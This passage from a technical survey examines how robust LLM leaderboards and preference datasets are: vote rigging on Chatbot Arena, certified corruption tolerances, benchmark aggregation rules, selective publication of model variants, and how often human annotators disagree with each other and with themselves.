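Worst-case removal deletes votes from real people. A leaderboard can also contain forged votes from fake accounts, genuine votes that someone later altered, and random clicks from visitors who didn't read the answers.

In a contest between two options, the removal count also measures how much forgery the result can withstand. If A leads by 1,000 wins and fewer than 1,000 of its wins are forged, A still has more wins than losses among the genuine votes. But that remaining lead may be due to chance, so an estimate of which option people really prefer has to account for chance and forgery together.

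### Added votes

Two research groups warned Arena in 2024 that dishonest voters could raise or lower a model's rank. Both tested this only in simulations based on past votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Yangsibo Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the removal study, examined the top five models in a snapshot of the leaderboard. Moving one of them to another place in the top five took between 163 and 3,756 votes. Reaching first place took 696 votes for the second-placed model and 3,127 for the fifth-placed model.

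Those figures count only votes in matches that included the chosen model. Most matches did not include it, so casting the 696 votes would have required about 45,000 matches. The simulation also left out defences such as bot detection and limits on voting. Arena knew of no real attempts at manipulation at the time, and it was adding logins and further checks against bots.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, started with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. They added 20,000 votes, a little over 1% of the data, to promote models ranked around 92nd on average. The models rose about four places when the attacker voted dishonestly only in their matches, and about ten when the attacker also did so in matches between other models. Those votes can help because all the Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another. The 20,000 includes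 every match the attacker took part in, so the corresponding figure from the other study is 45,000, not 696.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) examined a smaller set of just over 100,000 Arena votes and found that adding fewer than 2,000 votes was often enough to raise a model two or three places. Adding up to 10,000 raised some models by as many as 20 places. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, as the 2dN formula for two options would suggest.

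All these numbers are far larger than the two deletions that changed the leader in the 2024 Arena file. Two were enough there because the top two models were nearly tied and the search could remove any votes in the file, whereas an attacker can vote only on the matches the site offers.

### Random votes

Careless voters have no favourite, so they affect a ranking differently from people who forge votes. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) gave random outcomes to 10% of the votes in the same 2024 file and followed three models. Llama-2-13B rose from 39th to 34th place, Mistral-7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7B stayed at 21st.

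If 10% of the votes in a contest are random, a 60% share falls to 59% on average, so the leader stays ahead. The five-place moves therefore probably reflect luck in which votes changed and the small gaps between models in the middle of the table. When Zhao and colleagues instead made 10% of the votes favour the model they were following, all three models rose by at least four places. They point out that nobody knows what share of Arena's visitors vote carelessly.

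### A bet on the leader

Simulated attacks can show that a given number of votes is enough to do damage, but they can't guarantee that a smaller number is harmless. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, provide such a guarantee using a number they call the corruption tolerance, which a site would publish next to a claim such as "people prefer A to B". Except with a small probability α, either the claim is true or the number of forged or altered votes exceeds the tolerance.

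The method tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on A before each vote between A and B. With a bet of size λ, a win for A multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ/2, a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ/2, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If voters don't favour A, the game is fair at best. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 shows that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. With α at 5%, the threshold is 20 dollars. Because this limit covers the whole sequence of bets, the site can check the result after every vote without raising the error rate.

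A forged vote can multiply the wealth by 1 + λ/2 at most. If b votes may be forged, dividing the wealth by (1 + λ/2) b times removes everything they could have added. The claim withstands b forged votes if at least 20 dollars remain. In logarithms, the tolerance is

log(α × wealth) / log(1 + λ/2)

rounded down. The top of the fraction is the evidence left over after passing the threshold, and the bottom is the most evidence that one forged vote can fake.

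Altering a vote does more damage, because it can turn a loss into a win. That replaces a factor of 1 − λ/2 with 1 + λ/2, so the bottom of the fraction becomes

log[(1 + λ/2) / (1 − λ/2)]

which is about twice as large for small bets.

### An example with 10,000 votes

Suppose A has won 5,500 of 10,000 votes against B, with no ties, and the gambler bets 0.1 each time. Each win multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and each loss by 0.95, so

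log(wealth) = 5,500 × log(1.05) + 4,500 × log(0.95) ≈ 268.346 − 230.820 = 37.526

The dollar has grown to about 2 × 10¹⁶ dollars. The threshold of 20 has a logarithm of 2.996, which leaves a surplus of 34.530. Then

forged votes: 34.530 / 0.04879 ≈ 707.7
altered votes: 34.530 / 0.10008 ≈ 345.02

The claim withstands 707 forged votes or 345 altered ones. Erasing the lead outright would take 1,000 forged or 500 altered votes. The guarantee covers fewer because it also allows for luck in the genuine votes, and because a bet of 0.1 isn't the best choice for this margin:

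| Bet | Forged votes withstood | Altered votes withstood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 376 | 187 |
| 0.05 | 764 | 377 |
| 0.1 | 707 | 345 |
| 0.2 | 494 | 234 |
| 0.4 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

A gambler who bets 0.4 loses money even though A wins 55% of the votes, because the losses outweigh the wins. Very small bets are safe but build up evidence slowly. Nobody knows the best bet in advance, so Khosravi and Huo run 14 gamblers side by side, with bets from 1 down to 0.011. They reduce each gambler's wealth by what the bad votes could have added to it, then average the results.

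If A keeps winning a share 1/2 + d of the votes, each new vote eventually raises the tolerance by almost 2d forged votes, or d altered votes. Khosravi and Huo prove that no valid method can do much better when votes are independent and there are no ties. The tolerance for forged votes, as a share of the data, therefore approaches the removal fraction.

Altered votes need the higher penalty because someone who sees the votes before altering them can change only A's losses. In a simulation with two equally good models, altering 20 losses led to a false claim 37% of the time under the lower penalty and less than 5% of the time under the higher one.

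### The tolerance of real Arena votes

Khosravi and Huo applied the method to 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024. These are some of the pairs with the most votes:

| Leader | Other model | Votes | Wins minus losses | Forged votes withstood | Altered votes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B | 14,858 | 2,287 | 2,056 | 1,009 |
| Llama-3-70B | Snowflake Arctic | 6,418 | 1,923 | 1,771 | 862 |
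| Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Haiku | 7,510 | 1,480 | 1,301 | 635 |
| Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4-0125-preview | 7,190 | 222 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | Claude 3 Opus | 6,470 | 69 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The ranking of clearly separated models can withstand up to about 2,000 forged votes, nearly as many as it would take to erase their leads. When two models are close, a lead of 222 votes gives almost no protection and a lead of 69 gives none.

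Each row has its own 5% chance of error, so a site that made thousands of these claims could expect some to be false. Keeping the total chance of error at 5% across all the claims requires stronger evidence for each. Using the last 120 days of votes, the method could then support 613 of the 16,512 possible claims. Most of the possible claims concerned pairs that hadn't met in that period. GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on 5,868 votes, withstands 53 forged votes as a single claim, but the method gives no guarantee for it when all pairs are claimed together.

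An ordinary confidence interval gives much less protection against a well-timed attack. Khosravi and Huo replayed votes from three closely matched pairs of models and added 400 forged votes for the weaker model in one burst. An interval recalculated every 50 votes put the weaker model ahead in nearly every replay. It also did so in about 7% of replays with no forged votes, because each recalculation is another chance for a random error. Their own method put the weaker model ahead in at most 2.2% of replays.

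### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds even if attackers see every published tolerance and choose the worst moment to act. It requires only that the site choose each pair of models before the visitor votes, so votes can depend on one another and preferences can change over time.

Careless votes don't have to count against the tolerance. A random click is as likely to favour B as A, so it doesn't help the gambler. Votes from a visitor who always picks the answer on the left don't help either, as long as the site assigns the sides at random.

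The tolerance counts votes rather than people. A claim that withstands 2,000 forged votes is safe from one person with a handful of accounts, but not from someone who can easily create thousands. The tolerance also doesn't cover suppressed votes. If the real result was 5,500 to 5,500 and someone suppressed 1,000 of A's losses, the record would match the one in the example, with a tolerance of 707, although nobody had forged or altered a vote.

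The tolerances are also limited because each uses only direct matches between two models, while a Bradley–Terry ranking uses all matches. The two votes that changed the leader in the 2024 file came from matches with other models, so they wouldn't have affected the tolerance of a claim about the top two. A model's place on the leaderboard can therefore change while every guaranteed claim about pairs remains true.

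The most important problem that the tolerance leaves out is probably a biased pool of voters. Votes from an overrepresented group are still genuine, so the tolerance can be large even if most other people would prefer B. The choice of prompts can have a similar effect. In simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, adding up to 10,000 votes on prompts that suited a particular model raised some models by as many as 15 places. Each added vote was an honest judgement of the two answers, so a filter for dishonest votes could easily miss them.

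### The rule for combining results

How easily someone can rig a ranking also depends on how it combines separate results. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) studies this for benchmarks made up of many tasks, where developers can cheat by training a model on the test questions. It treats each task as a voter that ranks the models, and training on a task as bribing that voter. It calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first, assuming that training gives the model a perfect score on those tasks and changes nothing else.

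They compared four rules. A benchmark can rank models by their mean score, by their median score, or by mean win rate, which is the share of models that a model equals or beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. Under pairwise majority, the winner has to match or beat every rival on at least half the tasks. The table shows the number of tasks that the typical (median) model needed on two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard:

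| Rule | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

When models are ranked by mean score, a perfect score on one task can be well above the leader's, and the difference makes up for weaker results on other tasks. Ranking by mean win rate leaves less room for this because a model can't do better than first place on a task, and the leader is already near the top on most tasks.

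The difference matters less among the strongest models, which are the most likely to gain from cheating. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer was enough to put 0.98% of models first under the mean, 0.49% under mean win rate, and 0.33% under pairwise majority, which did slightly better. Finding the smallest set of tasks that puts a model first is NP-hard under mean win rate, but that offers little protection in practice, since ordinary optimisation software solved the problem for both benchmarks.

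Mean win rate makes it hard to rig the tasks, but the list of competitors can still be rigged because a model's result depends on which other models take part. Without ties, mean win rate gives the same ranking as the Borda count, and Fleisig and colleagues argue that Bradley–Terry leaderboards share the Borda count's known weaknesses. In their simulations, adding ten copies of a well-chosen existing model raised another model by up to 15 places, although most gains were between one and seven. Giving more weight to wins by strong models cut the largest gain to eight places but slightly increased the average gain.

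No rule can separate models whose results are nearly the same. Khosravi and Huo also tested five recent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. When they made claims about all pairs of models at once, they couldn't guarantee the order of the top two on any of the five benchmarks.

### Publishing only the best variant

A developer can also gain an advantage without any bad votes, by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the one with the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Arena of allowing this. One developer had tested 27 variants. The researchers also warned that Arena tells developers when testing begins and the alias their model appears under, which could make manipulation easier. Arena's operators published a response rejecting the accusation, and Fleisig and colleagues describe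 the extent of the problem as debated.

If 27 equally good variants get independent scores, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above their true level. With a confidence interval of ±5 displayed points, luck alone adds about five points, more than the two points that separated Arena's top two models in September 2026.

Khosravi and Huo simulated variants that were no better than their opponent, with 5,000 votes each. When the developer published the best of 27, the uncorrected method wrongly supported it 52% of the time. Multiplying the wealth threshold by the number of variants reduced the error rate to 2.5%. In the example with 5,500 wins, this would raise the threshold from 20 to 540 dollars but lower the tolerance only from 707 forged votes to 640. The correction works only if the site knows how many variants the developer tried, which is a reason to register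 them in advance.

Choosing the best variant isn't always misleading. If the variants differ in quality, the highest-scoring one is likely to be one of the better ones, and users benefit if the developer releases that same version. If the site keeps collecting votes after the release, the part of the score that came from luck also fades.

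## How often do annotators disagree with each other and with themselves?

A removal count is based on the votes as people cast them, but some of those votes would have been different if the site had shown the same pair of answers to someone else, or to the same person on another day.

### Agreement in early datasets

Early RLHF datasets had low agreement between annotators. *DMoERM* (2024), a paper on reward models, puts the usual rate at 60–75%, based on studies from 2019 to 2023. Two people choosing between two answers at random would agree 50% of the time.

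HH-RLHF, a set of about 169,000 comparisons from Anthropic (2022), has only one label per pair, but Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators' choices 63% of the time. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) later had three new people judge each of 1,000 of these pairs, and the new labels matched the old ones 59% of the time. In a smaller experiment in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), they matched 56% of the time. HH-RLHF may be an especially hard case, because its paired responses are much more alike than those in other datasets, according to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024).

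Suppose every pair has one right answer, and two people each miss it independently with probability e. They agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

which is 63% when e is about 25%. Wu estimates the noise behind the 63% figure at only 10–15%, but under this simple model that would produce agreement of about 75–82%. If pairs often have no single right answer, e isn't an error rate at all.

### Correcting for chance

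Raw agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement is the product of the two annotators' rates of using each label, summed over all labels (*Multi-Label Agreement*, 2026).

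Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs, each with a long answer and a short one, and agree on 70. If each picks the long answer 50 times, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40. If each picks the long answer 80 times, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% and kappa is (0.70 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.06.

The second pair of annotators have a low kappa even though both like long answers. Their kappa returns to 0.40 if the same choices are recorded as "left" or "right", with the sides assigned at random, because each label then comes up about half the time. Kappa for preference data therefore depends on what the labels stand for.

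De Langis and colleagues report a value of 0.25 for Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works with more than two annotators. If chance agreement is 50%, that corresponds to raw agreement of about 63%, the same as Anthropic's figure.

In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared research ideas, two human annotators gave the same verdict only 44% of the time but chose opposite sides only 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one called a tie and the other picked a side. On a leaderboard that counts ties as half-wins, this kind of disagreement changes the score half as much as choosing opposite sides does.

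### Datasets with several labels per pair

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two newer datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref's annotators chose the better response or a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues used the difference between each annotator's two scores as the preference. They called a pair of responses diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one preference was more than slight.

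| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3–5 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

The weighted kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so one between opposite ends of a five-point scale counts 16 times as much as one of a single point.

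The share of pairs on which annotators disagree depends partly on how many people judge each pair. If every annotator independently picks the more popular response 80% of the time, three annotators will disagree on 48% of pairs and four on 59%.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of response pairs on which annotators disagreed and assigned one or more causes to each pair. The most common cause was length, which they found in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one pair, the user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting was a cause in 20% of the MultiPref sample and 32% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and an underspecified prompt was a cause in 20% and 22%. In 20% of the MultiPref sample, both responses refused the request, but in different ways.

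They also found errors in 14% and 24% of the samples. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, take this to mean that annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of disagreements. But the error category covers mistakes in the AI's responses, such as invented facts, which annotators may miss or judge more or less serious. It doesn't cover misclicks or careless reading. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a researcher can usually attribute a disagreement to one of these differences, even if an annotator pressed the wrong button. Applying the same categories to pairs that everyone agreed on would show how much more common these differences are when people disagree.

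### Asking the same person again

Stable differences in taste could explain why people disagree with each other, but not why someone chooses differently when asked again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one of the few direct tests of whether people repeat their choices. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of the 75 (68%).

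Participants who had originally called one response "much better" chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) for "slightly better". A difference in that direction is plausible, but it is only about 1.4 standard errors, even assuming that the 75 answers from ten people are independent. The 32% of answers in which participants didn't choose the same response again probably include some changes to "about the same", not just changes to the other response.

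Suppose there are no ties and each annotator picks their usual favourite with probability q every time. An annotator who judges the same pair twice then makes the same choice both times with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 68% when q is 0.8. At that value of q, one in five recorded comparisons goes against the annotator's usual preference.

A ranking can survive many annotators changing their votes. Suppose A leads by 196 in 10,000 votes, and 32% of the voters, or 3,200 people, switch sides when asked again. If switches in each direction are equally likely, most of them cancel out, the lead typically moves by about 113 votes, and A stays ahead about 96% of the time. But a slight bias toward B, perhaps from the wording of the instructions, can erase the lead. This happens if 1,649 people switch from A to B and 1,551 switch from B to A.

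Judgements of similarity are steadier than preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later saw the same pairs in reverse order. They repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, which is harder than choosing the same side twice. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people can judge the similarity of two responses consistently and still be unsure which one they prefer.

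### Scores for similar prompts

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeated judgements in existing data. They found 60,556 pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated in PRISM, where people score responses on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by 15 points or more in 54% of these pairs. The share fell to 21% with a stricter threshold of twice the annotator's own standard deviation.

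These percentages are weak evidence of inconsistency, because the pairs seem to be matched only by prompt, not by answer. PRISM shows people several models' answers to the same prompt, and someone who gives a good answer 90 and a poor one 40 is being consistent. If inconsistent judgement were the main cause, the rate should also fall as the prompts become more alike, but it is 54.0% when the search includes loosely similar prompts and 54.8% when it is limited to identical ones.

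A smaller set of 683 pairs comes closer to a true repeat. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs (19.9%), and 44 of those 136 had exactly the same prompt, response and model. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

An annotator who gives the same response different scores on two occasions may not be inconsistent, because the conversation before it may have been different or the competing answers may have been better or worse. A change in score also matters less than a change in which response the annotator prefers. An annotator who becomes more generous and adds 20 points to every score will still prefer the same response.

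Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests were. They picked three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged to be the same request in different words. Of the 281 pairs of ratings, 71% differed by at most 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels.

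That pair is less clear-cut than the extreme case suggests. Annotators rated the first wording 80 on average and the second 65, so as a group they found the first more harmful. They may have reacted to surface wording or seen a real difference between "ignoring alarms" and the second prompt's mention of maximising power output. For two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, the average ratings were identical, and only 5% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart.

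### Choices swapped in secret

In Wu's experiment, 50 people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some choices, participants saw the response they had selected on a new page and were asked to explain why. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected response under a heading that falsely labeled it as the participant's choice.

Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 trials, so 91% went unnoticed. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In an earlier experiment with photographs of faces, people missed 87% of swaps.

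One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When the page swapped in the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. But only 21% of the justifications clearly drew on the swapped response like this. Another 34.5% matched the response the person had originally chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match either. Many participants apparently remembered their original reasons and either didn't notice or didn't mention that the text had changed.

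The experiment shows that people often fail to notice when the answer they chose has been changed and can defend the wrong one, so their written reasons are weak evidence of a settled preference. It doesn't show how often they would pick the same response again, because no participant made the same choice twice. The 91% is therefore not an error rate for preference labels. Nobody swaps answers in ordinary data collection, and the page in this experiment showed only one response, with no "A" or "B" to compare against.

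### Four explanations

Researchers explain disagreement in several ways, and the explanations predict different things when someone repeats or clarifies the question.

| Explanation | Same person, asked again | What would reduce disagreement | Effect of deleting the dissenting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake or inattention | Often changes | More careful reading | Improves the data if it really was a mistake |
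| Ambiguous question | May stay the same | A clearer prompt or criterion | Hides the ambiguity |
| Lasting difference in taste or values | Usually stays the same | Nothing about the procedure | Removes a real preference |
| Preference formed on the spot | Changes with wording or context | A standard wording, though this favours one context | Leaves a majority label that may be just as unstable |

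The best way to identify annotators' mistakes is to let them check their own work. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people decided whether one sentence followed from another, explained their labels, and later judged whether their own and each other's explanations were valid. After these checks, many items with several labels were left with only one. Some of the original variation had been error, though real disagreement remained. An annotator rejecting their own earlier reasoning is better evidence of a mistake than a colleague rejecting it, since the colleague may just see things differently. Nobody seems to have tried this kind of self-checking on a large set of AI preference comparisons.

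Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of disagreement in the data from de Langis and colleagues. They blurred the text so that annotators had to move a mouse over the words to read them. Annotators who disagreed read about as much of the text as those who agreed (57% and 58% of the words), and read it slightly more slowly. They were also more likely to go back and forth between the two responses. That looks more like indecision than haste, although the differences were small and the blurring may have changed how people read.

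**Ambiguity.** "Which response is more helpful?" means different things to someone who wants information and someone who wants reassurance. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that both people may answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the misunderstanding. Changing the question might reveal it. In a *DMoERM* experiment, annotators agreed more about the overall winner after they had scored five separate qualities, such as readability and logic. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, even though annotators confirmed that both versions described the same task.

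**Lasting differences.** *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for disagreement that comes from subjectivity or from several plausible answers. Repeated judgements by several people could measure how much of it lasts. If annotator i chooses response A with probability q_i, then the rate at which people agree with themselves exceeds the rate at which they agree with each other by

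2 Var(q_i)

where the variance is taken across annotators. When everyone has the same q, the difference is zero, however noisy the choices are. When half the annotators always choose A and half always choose B, people agree with themselves 100% of the time and with each other 50% of the time.

The available figures, 68% for self-agreement and around 63% for agreement with others, can't be reliably compared because they come from different people judging different pairs. The small gap between them would otherwise suggest that lasting differences between annotators are small. Indirect evidence suggests that these differences are larger. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could pick several labels but chose only one in 83% of responses, which suggests that individuals had clear views and disagreed with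 one another, though those views could still change from one day to the next.

Demographic categories are a poor substitute for repeated judgements. *Who and What?* (2026) attributes much of the variation in labels to how individual annotators react to particular items, rather than to their characteristics alone.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that a question can have several valid answers. They had 20 Malaysian participants mark responses to local questions as acceptable or not, with three people judging three responses per question. For 79% of the 107 questions, at least two responses won majority approval. One of their examples is Malaysia's year of independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

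The 79% is less informative than it looks. Participants approved 65% of all responses. If they had approved each response independently at random with that probability, about 80% of questions would still have had two or more responses approved by a majority. The written reasons are better evidence of different points of view. Someone can also find two responses acceptable and still consistently prefer one of them.

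Psychologists have long found that people form some preferences only when asked, based on whatever seems relevant at the time. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these constructed preferences from "non-attitudes", which are answers from people who have no preference at all. Of 44 exact repeats with inconsistent answers, they classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They classified every inconsistency over a greeting or similar routine exchange as a non-attitude, but their method almost guaranteed this because it asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content. Because they chose only inconsistent cases, their results can't be used to estimate how common either kind is.

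*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that labels also shift with the annotator's state at the time, and notes that datasets rarely record that state. To separate this effect from that of wording, researchers would have to show the same people the same pair of responses on several days, changing the wording and order independently.

### What to do with a dissenting label

If three annotators prefer A and one prefers B, deleting the dissenting label turns a 75% preference into a unanimous one. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the estimated score gap between the two responses goes from log(3), or about 1.1, to infinity. Deletion is easy to justify if the fourth annotator admits to a misclick, but much harder if the only reason is that the label is in the minority.

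Such cleaning also makes conclusions look more robust. Suppose 100 people split 60–40 in favour of A, which gives a removal fraction of 20%. If a quality filter deletes half of the minority votes, A leads 60–20 and the removal fraction rises to 50%, although nobody's preference has changed. A removal test on filtered data needs to account for the filter.

When labels are unstable, discarding weak preferences can be reasonable if the conclusion is limited to the preferences that remain. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on "much better" preferences because people repeated these more often. That left 291 of 821 judgements, so its 72.8% accuracy applies to clear preferences and not to the weaker ones that made up much of the data. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a weak preference can also be defensible, such as when someone chooses A in 75% of contexts. They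 would exclude or downweight answers from people with no preference, though a single label isn't enough to identify these people.

Another option is to train reward models to predict disagreement as well as an average score, as Zhang and colleagues did. At identifying pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, ordinary reward models scored 0.40 to 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. Zhang and colleagues' models scored 0.58 to 0.65, which is better but still far from reliable.

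Xu and colleagues argue that preserving human disagreement is valuable in itself. They compare it to the way a court decides a case by majority vote but also publishes the dissenting opinions. They ask dataset builders to release each annotator's labels, as HelpSteer2's developers did after first publishing only averages.

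## How many annotators must be removed to change the result?

The number of annotators a conclusion depends on can tell a very different story from the number of comparisons it depends on.

### A panel judging one pair

Suppose five annotators judge the same two responses, and three prefer A while two prefer B. Removing one of the three leaves a tie, and removing two puts B ahead.

Such narrow splits are common. If 60% of people prefer A, a panel of five splits 3–2, in either direction, 58% of the time. If 80% prefer A, it still splits 3–2 26% of the time. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026, *In the Eye of the Beholder*) asked panels of five whether a statement followed from a sentence or from a picture. The panels split 3–2 on 39 of 225 sentences and 46 of 225 pictures. Annotators rated their confidence on those items at about 4.7 out of 6, which suggests the splits came more from conflicting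 readings than from guesswork.

A small panel can also pick the response that most people like less. With 60% support for A, the chance that a panel of three picks B is

0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² ≈ 0.35

A single annotator picks B 40% of the time, and adding two more people lowers that risk by only five points, to 35%. A panel of five picks B 32% of the time, and it takes about 65 people to lower the risk to 5%.

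Unreliable verdicts on single pairs don't necessarily make a ranking unreliable. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias et al., 2026) defines a ranking's stability as the average Kendall's τ between the ranking from all annotators and the ranking from a random subset of them. It states that stability under majority voting must be below 1 if even one item's majority label depends on a single vote, but the proof also requires the models' scores to be close enough for a changed label to alter their order. A dataset full of 3–2 splits can still produce a stable ranking if the models' scores are far apart.

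### Twenty annotators and 10,000 comparisons

Now suppose that 20 annotators each compare models A and B 500 times:

| Annotators | Each person's split, A–B | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300–200 | 900–600 |
| 16 | 247–253 | 3,952–4,048 |
| 1 | 248–252 | 248–252 |
| All 20 | | 5,100–4,900 |

Removing one of the three people who favour A cuts the lead from 200 to 100. Removing two leaves a tie at 4,500 each, and removing all three puts B ahead by 4,300 to 4,200. Deleting 201 of A's wins also reverses the result. Removing the three people deletes far more comparisons, 1,500, because it also deletes their votes for B.

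With two options, the calculation is simple. You subtract each annotator's votes for B from their votes for A, sort the annotators from the largest difference to the smallest, and remove them in that order until the differences of those removed add up to more than A's lead.

The number of comparisons that must be removed is a poor guide to the number of annotators. If all 20 annotators had split 255–245, the total would still be 5,100–4,900 and deleting 201 comparisons would still reverse it. But removing annotators could not reverse it, because everyone left would favour A. If all 20 instead had the same 51% preference for A and made every choice independently, chance alone would make their individual margins vary by about 22 votes, and removing around six annotators would typically reverse the result.

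In the table, 17 of the 20 annotators lean toward B. If each person had one vote, B would therefore win by a wide margin, but that would be misleading too. A lean of four or six votes in 500 could easily arise by chance, so most of these people may have no preference.

With many models, an annotator's influence on a score gap is roughly the sum of the influence scores of that person's comparisons:

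Ψ_a = Σ ψ_n, over every comparison n made by annotator a

The analyst ranks annotators by Ψ_a, removes them starting from the top, and refits the model. Refitting matters more here than when deleting single comparisons, because one annotator can account for a large part of the data.

The best evidence on how well these sums work comes from a different task. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) studied MultiNLI, a dataset for which crowdworkers wrote sentences that agreed with, contradicted or were neutral toward a given one. Ranking workers by their summed scores gave much the same order as ranking them by the true effect of removing them, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86. The sums usually understated the effect, so the method is better at finding whom to remove than at predicting how many must be removed. The number of examples a worker had written,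 which reached 35,000, didn't predict that worker's influence.

### Why one person's comparisons are correlated

An annotator who likes long answers brings that taste to every comparison, and so does one who dislikes jargon or reads only the opening lines. Knowing how someone judged one pair therefore helps to predict how they will judge the next. If each annotator makes m comparisons and any two by the same person have correlation ρ, then N comparisons carry about as much information about the average preference as

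N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Even a tiny correlation matters when m is large. Suppose the share of comparisons that people award to A differs from person to person with a standard deviation of five percentage points. That makes ρ about 0.01, and 10,000 comparisons from 20 people are then worth about 1,670 independent ones. More work from the same 20 people could never raise the total above 2,000.

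The same formula applies when several judges make correlated errors on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges with an average correlation of 0.39 were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones.

Confidence intervals that ignore these correlations are too narrow. In the example with 20 annotators, A wins 51% of the 10,000 comparisons. Treating the comparisons as independent gives a 95% interval of 50.02% to 51.98%, so A's lead is barely significant. Calculating the interval from the differences between the 20 annotators widens it to about 49.2% to 52.8%, and the lead is no longer significant. Survey researchers routinely make this correction, known as clustering standard errors by respondent. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) applies it to data from people who rated at most eight descriptions each, while preference annotators often make thousands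 of comparisons.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how many more ratings a comparison needs when it accounts for this problem. They simulated comparisons between two models by resampling real ratings. One version drew raters separately for each item, as if every rating came from someone new, and the other kept track of people across items. On a set of social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20, keeping track of people raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures and doubled it on three others.

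### How few people do the work

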